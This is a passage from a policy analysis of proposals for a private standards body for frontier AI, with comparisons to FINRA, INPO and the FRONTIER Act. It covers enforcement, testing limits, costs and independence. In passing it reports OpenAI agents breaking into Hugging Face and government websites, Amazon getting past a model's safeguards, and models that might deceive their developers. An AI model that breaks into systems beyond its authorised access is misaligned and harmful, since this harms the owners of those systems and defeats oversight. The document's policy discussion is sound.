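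Daniel King also points out gaps in the size tiers. A company must exceed both the revenue and the spending thresholds, so one that had spent $20 billion but not yet sold anything would face only the lightest duties. The government could raise the 10²⁶ threshold but not lower it, even if better methods let developers build equally dangerous models with less computing power.

Violating the reporting and verification rules could bring a penalty of up to $1 million a day. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the commerce secretary could suspend its development, release or internal use. An initial order would last at most 45 days. A final order could last 90 days and be renewed, and the developer could challenge it in court. Ignoring an order could bring a penalty of $10 million a day, and anyone who ignored one wilfully could go to prison.

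This would be the only way for the government, including the president, to restrict a model for posing such a risk. If the bill had been law in June, the Commerce Department could not have used export controls to stop Anthropic's models for that reason. It would have had to describe the danger and state what would end the order, although it might still have claimed other grounds for acting.

The bill avoids most of the legal problems of a private regulator. Rival developers would not have to agree on anything, so the bill contains no antitrust exemption. Verifiers could report a dangerous model, but only government officials could ban it. Developers would have less influence over the rules than in Thomas's plan, and the government would need enough expertise to tell good verifiers from bad ones. SAFA could still write standards, but its approval of an auditor would have no legal force unless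 the department adopted it.

According to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. The House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee, and had recorded no further action by September. The bill grew out of a draft of nearly 300 pages that more than 200 state legislators had opposed because it would override state laws. The new version would override fewer of them, but it would still bar states from imposing new rules on developers about auditing, disclosing catastrophic risks or reporting incidents. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in mid-September that Congress had reached no consensus on AI and that Trump still opposed regulation.

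### Cato's case against copying FINRA

An essay from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, accepts that private experts should test AI models but argues against putting all the experts in one powerful body. Its argument is close to Frazier's, so the two should not count as independent support for each other. According to the essay, William O. Douglas wanted the SEC to keep a shotgun "behind the door" while the exchanges regulated themselves. Congress gave the SEC much more control in 1975, after self-regulation had proved inadequate.

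Cato expects an AI body to follow the same path. If it could keep a company's model off the market, courts would insist on government approval, hearings and appeals. Each would make the body slower and more like the agency it was meant to improve on. With weaker supervision, the body would exercise public power without accountability.

The essay proposes several smaller private bodies, each supervised by an agency that already knows the subject. One for hacking risks might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and another for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. CAISI would decide which models count as frontier models and set minimum standards for testing them. The private bodies could run tests and update their methods freely, but an agency would have to make any decision to punish a company or stop a release, or promptly review it before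 it took effect.

This resolves much of the constitutional difficulty well, and specialists may well design better tests. It works less well for general-purpose models. The same model can help with hacking and biology, so its developer might need several approvals. No existing agency is clearly responsible for a model that deceives its developer. Cato also acknowledges that companies might look for the most lenient body. CAISI's minimum standards would limit this but not prevent it.

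Graham Steele reaches a similar view of private bodies in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Framework of Regulation* (2026), written for the progressive Roosevelt Institute. He gives such bodies a narrow role and argues that they cannot replace public oversight.

| Design | Funding | Compulsion | Sanctions | Supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFA, September 2026 | Not announced | None | None announced | None |
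| Thomas, April | Fees from developers | Membership required by law | Fines, suspension of a model or a bar on operating | A new federal agency |
| Thomas, July | Levy on computing providers | Membership required by law | Extra tests and monitoring; mainly the supervisor suspends models or imposes large fines | A new agency within the Commerce Department |
| FRONTIER Act | Developers pay their auditors and verifiers | Duties depend on size | Penalties through the courts; the commerce secretary can suspend a model | Commerce Department licenses verifiers |
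| Cato Institute | Not specified | Left to Congress | An agency imposes or reviews serious sanctions | A different agency for each type of risk |

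## Whether the forces behind the earlier bodies exist in frontier AI

Nuclear utilities listened to INPO because they feared one another's accidents, their shared insurer and the NRC, while securities dealers needed the NASD to do business. Responsible Care had weaker pressures behind it and achieved less. A standards authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic founded without a statute would depend on similar pressures.

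### Whether one lab's trouble spreads to the others

The events of June 2026 are good evidence of shared fate. The Commerce Department's directive led Anthropic to switch off two models. Soon afterwards OpenAI agreed to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, apparently because officials were alarmed about a competitor.

But officials may have worried about both models because both were good at hacking, which would also fit the timing. In that case, OpenAI would have faced limits even if Anthropic's launch had gone perfectly, and it would have gained nothing by helping Anthropic improve its safeguards.

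Lawsuits are weaker evidence, because each company answers for its own chatbot. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on AI companies from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, reports that families have sued OpenAI and Google, alleging that chatbots encouraged or affirmed users' self-harm before their suicides. A verdict against OpenAI might encourage more people to sue Google, but Google would not owe any of the damages.

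One lawsuit does threaten several labs together. In September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI over an alleged deal to slow down AI development (So, 2026, *Chatbot subscribers accuse AI giants of antitrust law breach*). Altman, Musk and Hassabis had just publicly supported Amodei's call for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times. The subscribers object to the companies cooperating, so the suit gives labs a reason to avoid working together, whereas the nuclear utilities' common danger gave them a reason to cooperate.

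At least one rival, Cohere, also benefited from Anthropic's trouble. Cohere presents itself as an alternative to American suppliers, and it reported "huge" interest from customers after the June directive (Riehl (2026), in *Cohere sees “huge” inbound after the US blocks Anthropic’s latest models*). These were enquiries rather than sales, and Cohere had every reason to advertise them. Still, foreign customers had just learned that the US government could cut off an American model without warning, and neither OpenAI nor Google could promise that this wouldn't happen to their models. The directive may have hurt American labs as a group while helping foreign ones.

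A lab can also lose business by being stricter than its competitors. Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract because it would not allow unrestricted use of its model, citing concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Several competitors were seeking defence work.

The labs do share a reputation among people who follow AI closely. In July a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open models. In September more than 100 AI experts signed a letter calling for independent oversight of all the most advanced AI companies, not just OpenAI (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Canadian experts back call for independent watchdogs*).

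President Trump, however, dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes". On 29 September he and the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment, days after OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had got into websites of the Commerce Department and the SEC. *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), a critical account, says the commitment recommends internal controls and leaves audits to the companies' own boards. The commitment names no public authority to receive reports or impose penalties. After OpenAI's incidents, the AI companies had much less to fear from the federal government than the utilities had in 1979, when the Senate responded to Three Mile Island by voting for a limited ban on building nuclear plants.

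### Who would pay for a disaster

AI developers have no common liability pool like the one the Price-Anderson Act created for nuclear operators, and they do not jointly own an insurer. If a court held one developer liable for a catastrophe, the others would owe nothing and might gain its customers.

Congress could give AI developers a strong reason to pay for inspections of their competitors by making them share liability for accidents. For example, it could require each developer to carry $1 billion of insurance and make all developers share the part of any claim above that amount in proportion to the computing power they used. If a competitor's model then caused $11 billion of damage, a developer that used 30 percent of the computing power would owe $3 billion.

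Such a pool would be harder to run than the nuclear one. A reactor accident can be traced to a particular plant and its owner, but an attack carried out with AI might involve one company's model, another company's software and a criminal who deceived both companies. If the attacker used a free copy of an open model, the developer might have earned nothing from it, and a foreign developer might refuse to pay. For now the labs' common interest comes mainly from the threat of government action against all of them, and that threat has been erratic.

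### What a non-member could lose

SAFA would need some way to make staying outside expensive. Several things could serve, but its founders control few of them.

| What a developer could lose | Who could withhold it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Cloud companies, mainly Amazon, Microsoft and Google | Some developers own data centres or can buy computing in China |
| Insurance | Commercial insurers | Developers can go without cover unless the law or a customer demands it |
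| Government contracts | Each public agency | An agency may want fewer restrictions on a model, not more |
| Access to leading models | The labs that built them | A competitor has its own models |
| The American market | Congress and federal agencies | People can copy an open model from abroad |

Computing power is the strongest of these. The United States and China together hold 90 percent of the world's supply, according to data from the research firm Epoch AI reported by Fortune (2026). A European or Canadian developer that lost access to American computing would struggle to replace it, while a Chinese developer could use domestic suppliers. Google sells computing and would be a founder of SAFA, but antitrust law makes it risky for Google to join other cloud companies in a boycott.

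Altman's forum would use access to AI models as an incentive, making them available to "nations and companies that participate and follow the rules", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). The threat of losing access is much weaker against another frontier developer, which has its own models, and frontier developers are the companies SAFA most needs to discipline.

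Governments could help by requiring safety tests in their contracts and excluding companies that fail to meet standards. The Irish Examiner's *Big Tech shouldn't be writing the rules for AI* points out that public procurement accounts for about 13 percent of GDP in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. However, that figure includes everything from roads to medicines, and Anthropic's experience with the Pentagon shows that a large customer can also punish a lab for being cautious.

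A body that cannot exclude firms itself can rely on another institution to do so. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) gives the example of the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries set up in 1989 to write standards against money laundering. Countries that ignore its standards risk being blacklisted in the financial markets. Brookings, which discloses that Google and Meta are donors, argues that without enforcement a standard is "only a suggestion". Regulators or insurers could give SAFA's standards similar force by adopting them. But governments created the task force, whereas the White House told the AI companies to agree among themselves first.

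In the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the consultancy Monument Advocacy sees no harm in voluntary membership at first, noting that NASD membership was voluntary for decades. An AI body could likewise spend its first years learning how to test models. He adds that FINRA changed its expulsion rules after the appeals court ruled in Alpine's case, and that a district court rejected the firm's broader challenge in April 2026. Compulsory membership is therefore still possible if an agency reviews the harshest penalties before they take effect. But the comparison with the early NASD is too favorable to SAFA, because staying out of the NASD was costly from the start.

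### Whether labs could grade one another

INPO's inspectors evaluated technology and operating practices they already knew. American reactors differed in design, but an experienced operator could recognise bad habits in another plant's control room. A frontier lab, by contrast, may replace its main product several times a year, and its own engineers can't fully predict what the new one will do.

Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy, argues that "there is no settled science of frontier assessment". Nguyen was the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and Tabassi was chief AI adviser at the government's standards institute. They describe three technical problems:

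- Models outgrow the tests. Once every new model gets nearly full marks, the test cannot tell a more dangerous one from a less dangerous one.
- Testers often do not report how uncertain their results are.
- A certificate goes out of date when the developer changes the model.

The second problem could determine whether a model passes. Suppose SAFA required extra safeguards for any model that can complete more than 15 percent of a certain kind of hacking task. A model that completes 12 of 100 sampled tasks would appear to be below the limit. But with a sample that small, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere between 7 and 20 percent, so two honest testers could easily reach opposite verdicts.

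Rare failures are harder still to measure. If a model behaves well in 1,000 independent trials, its true failure rate could be as high as about 3 in 1,000. At that rate, a model used 10 million times a day would fail about 30,000 times a day. More trials would narrow the range, but only for situations the testers thought to include.

Peers could judge how a lab works before anyone knows how to measure exactly how dangerous its models are, just as INPO sent out its first teams while it was still writing its criteria. Peers could check whether the lab ran the tests it promised, whether staff can safely report problems and who has the authority to stop a release. The Future of Life Institute's index does some of this from outside. Its seven reviewers graded nine companies using 37 indicators, and the index reports that some safety frameworks lacked numerical thresholds or independent audits.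 At Google DeepMind, it was unclear which internal body could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement.

The index relied on public documents and a survey that only five of the nine companies answered. Reviewers could weight the evidence as they chose, and the institute published only their average grades, so readers cannot tell how much the reviewers disagreed. SAFA's inspectors would need a more consistent scale before they could rank labs in front of one another's chief executives.

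The other difficulty would be getting inside the labs. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy say companies now decide for each release whether to let outsiders test the model, and the testing is done under confidentiality agreements. Nuclear utilities could lend INPO their staff without helping a competitor, but an OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks inspecting Anthropic might learn enough about its training methods to help OpenAI catch up.

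The labs do work together when they give up little by it. Brookings mentions shared standards for connecting models to outside tools and letting AI agents communicate. These make every company's products more useful without revealing how anyone trains a model. Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards by using the model, so Anthropic did not have to explain how the model was built. SAFA could protect secrets by employing permanent inspectors and showing competitors only the ratings, but it would then lose one of INPO's main benefits, which was that borrowed staff took good ideas back to their own companies.

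### The developers outside

The table gives some of the index's grades, based on evidence up to 3 June 2026.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C− |
| Z.ai | D− | F | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | F | D− |
| xAI | F | D− | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

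SAFA's three founders have the highest overall grades. If the index is roughly right, SAFA would start without the adverse selection that King and Lenox saw signs of in Responsible Care, but it would leave out the developers that most need inspecting. According to Lawfare, Musk's company was the only major frontier lab that did not belong to an earlier effort, the Frontier Model Forum.

The grades partly measure how much a company publishes, which counts against the Chinese developers. The index says the ratings for Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek largely reflect Chinese regulation, not the companies' own leadership on safety. Unlike SAFA, the Chinese government could force these companies to take more care even if they never joined an American body.

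Open models pose a different problem, because nobody can recall copies once they are released. In July most of the biggest AI companies, though not Anthropic, signed a letter from Nvidia's Jensen Huang supporting open models (Nichols (2026), in *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI*). A body that tried to restrict these models would face opposition from companies it hoped to recruit.

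Competition from outsiders also limits what members will promise. The index finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits. Some made their pledges depend on what competitors do. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of a pause, but they wanted well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, to stop at the same time and on terms that others could verify. SAFA's members might accept audits and modest delays, but they are unlikely to accept a long delay while a developer outside the group catches up.

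### Cohere's charge of a cartel

Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, objects to the leading labs writing the rules at all. In Cohere's *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?*, published on 13 September, he accuses them of using fear to win exemptions from competition law and dictate terms to everyone else. He writes that AI "needs guardrails" and does not oppose regulation.

Gomez's main precedent is the credit-rating industry. In 1975 the SEC wanted reliable bond ratings for its rules on how much capital firms must hold. It gave official status to three agencies but, he writes, never published criteria for others to qualify. Twenty-five years later there were still only three. Bond issuers paid for the ratings, and the agencies later gave their top grade to securities backed by risky mortgages that collapsed. He also cites a 1985 European exemption from competition law for carmakers, who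 had argued that cars were so complex and safety-critical that their makers should control who sold and serviced them.

Cohere competes with these labs and stands to gain if customers distrust them, though that doesn't make Gomez wrong. His rating-agency example applies best to one of SAFA's planned tasks, deciding who is qualified to audit AI companies. If the founders approved only a few auditors and kept the criteria vague, they could protect both their favourites and themselves. Published criteria and a right of appeal would remove much of this danger.

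The cartel charge is less convincing when applied to safety testing. A cartel raises prices or restricts supply, and a test does neither unless failing it keeps a product off the market. The labs can also point to Hassabis's plan, which would exempt less capable models and give open-source representatives seats on the board. The exemption should spare most small developers the cost. But a joint slowdown would restrict supply, so SAFA's founders would probably answer Gomez more persuasively if they kept it out of SAFA's work.

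Like Thomas, Hoefer would give members no say over which companies the rules cover. He thinks this is especially important because an AI body could start with only a handful of labs.

### What the body would cost

A serious testing body would be expensive by the standards of most regulators but not by those of the AI industry. Suppose it employed 500 specialists at $1 million each and spent as much again on computing:

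(500 × $1 million) + $500 million = $1 billion a year

A budget of $1 billion would be about ten times INPO's in 2010 and somewhat less than FINRA plans to spend in 2026. It would be about 0.14 percent of the roughly $740 billion in capital spending that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan for 2026.

Alphabet, through Google, is the only one of those four companies among SAFA's founders. An equal split would cost each founder $333 million a year. A lab that earns $30 billion a year from its models would lose nearly $1.6 billion in sales if the government made it withdraw all of them for 19 days, about as long as Anthropic's two models were unavailable. Paying a third of SAFA's costs would be worthwhile if this prevented one such shutdown every four or five years. But SAFA could not promise that, because its approval would not bind the Commerce Department.

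Smaller members would need a different formula. For a developer that spent $10 billion on AI over three years, the threshold for the FRONTIER Act's top tier, a fee of $333 million a year would equal a tenth of its spending. At 0.14 percent of annual spending, it would owe less than $5 million a year.

Money is therefore not the main obstacle, but finding the 500 people may be, since Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy write that the expertise has increasingly moved into private companies. Many of the best candidates would come from the labs they would test, and some might own shares in them. The government is also short of this capacity, according to the abstract of Frazier's paper on Legal Theory Blog.

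### Independence from the labs and the White House

Steele argues that private bodies should have only a narrow role, partly to avoid a system that favours a few established companies and their investors "at the public's expense".

One reply is that the government might do worse. Stavros Gadinis, who earlier studied how the SEC treated large and small brokerages, argues for independent standards and audits instead of a regulator controlled by the White House (*Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, 2026). He says AI companies already have internal safety systems that auditors could examine. It is reasonable to doubt that an administration whose president calls the risks a hoax would regulate them well. But Gadinis argues for an independent body, and SAFA has not yet shown that it would be independent of its founders. Audits also don't settle who would act on a bad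 result. At Peach Bottom, INPO correctly diagnosed the problems for years, but the managers stayed until the NRC closed the plant.

Hoefer has a more direct answer to Steele's fear that the arrangement could become permanent. He would have any compulsory scheme expire after five years unless Congress voted to renew it, and the body would have to show that it had improved security without becoming a cartel. The deadline would help if Congress had good evidence by then, so the body would need to collect and publish results from the beginning. The American Chemistry Council is a poor model for this because it refused researchers' requests for its membership records.

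Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy also worry about industry money, but they support building a body and treat their objections as design problems. Like Gomez, they compare companies that fund their own evaluators to bond issuers that paid for their own ratings. They consider FINRA's public governors only a partial remedy, because the governors' conflicts of interest can change over time and pull the board away from the public's priorities. FINRA's recent request for an industry majority shows that this safeguard can also be temporary.

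They would have only neutral funders pay the people who define what counts as "safe" or "tested", and have AI companies pay for shared testing equipment, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering organisation. If 50 of the 500 specialists wrote the definitions, neutral funders would need about $50 million a year to pay them, which a government or a group of large foundations could afford. However, Congress might refuse, and a foundation's donors might own shares in AI companies.

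### A national body for an international problem

In July, Yoshua Bengio criticised the slow move to compulsory tests. He went further in September, telling AFP that AI is "an international challenge, a bit like nuclear weapons", and that the world needs to govern it through treaties, institutions and democratic safeguards (The Korea Times, *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio*, 2026). He insisted that every company must comply. In October, he and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, joined 400 scientists in calling for a global oversight body, according to *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for global AI oversight* (2026), a report in The News International.

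SAFA would satisfy none of this, since it would be American, private and voluntary. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy expect governments in Europe and Asia to be reluctant to let an American body funded by industry set international standards. They also doubt the public would trust tests that covered only what companies and security agencies fear and ignored jobs, privacy and inequality.

The best reply is that treaties take years and something imperfect could start sooner. Mueller and Yoo (2026), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, call private standards the most promising "second-best" approach when practical constraints rule out the ideal one. But they mean voluntary standards that many different groups develop through an open process, not standards set by three companies in private. Their argument therefore supports SAFA only if it opens its process to other groups.

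The nuclear industry eventually extended peer inspections abroad when it founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators after Chernobyl. An AI body would find this harder because a report on a badly run reactor is merely embarrassing, but one on how a model breaks into power grids might help an attacker. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy also warn that a body with early access to every lab's models would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. American officials would probably want to classify its most serious findings, and foreign governments would then have to trust its verdicts without seeing the evidence.
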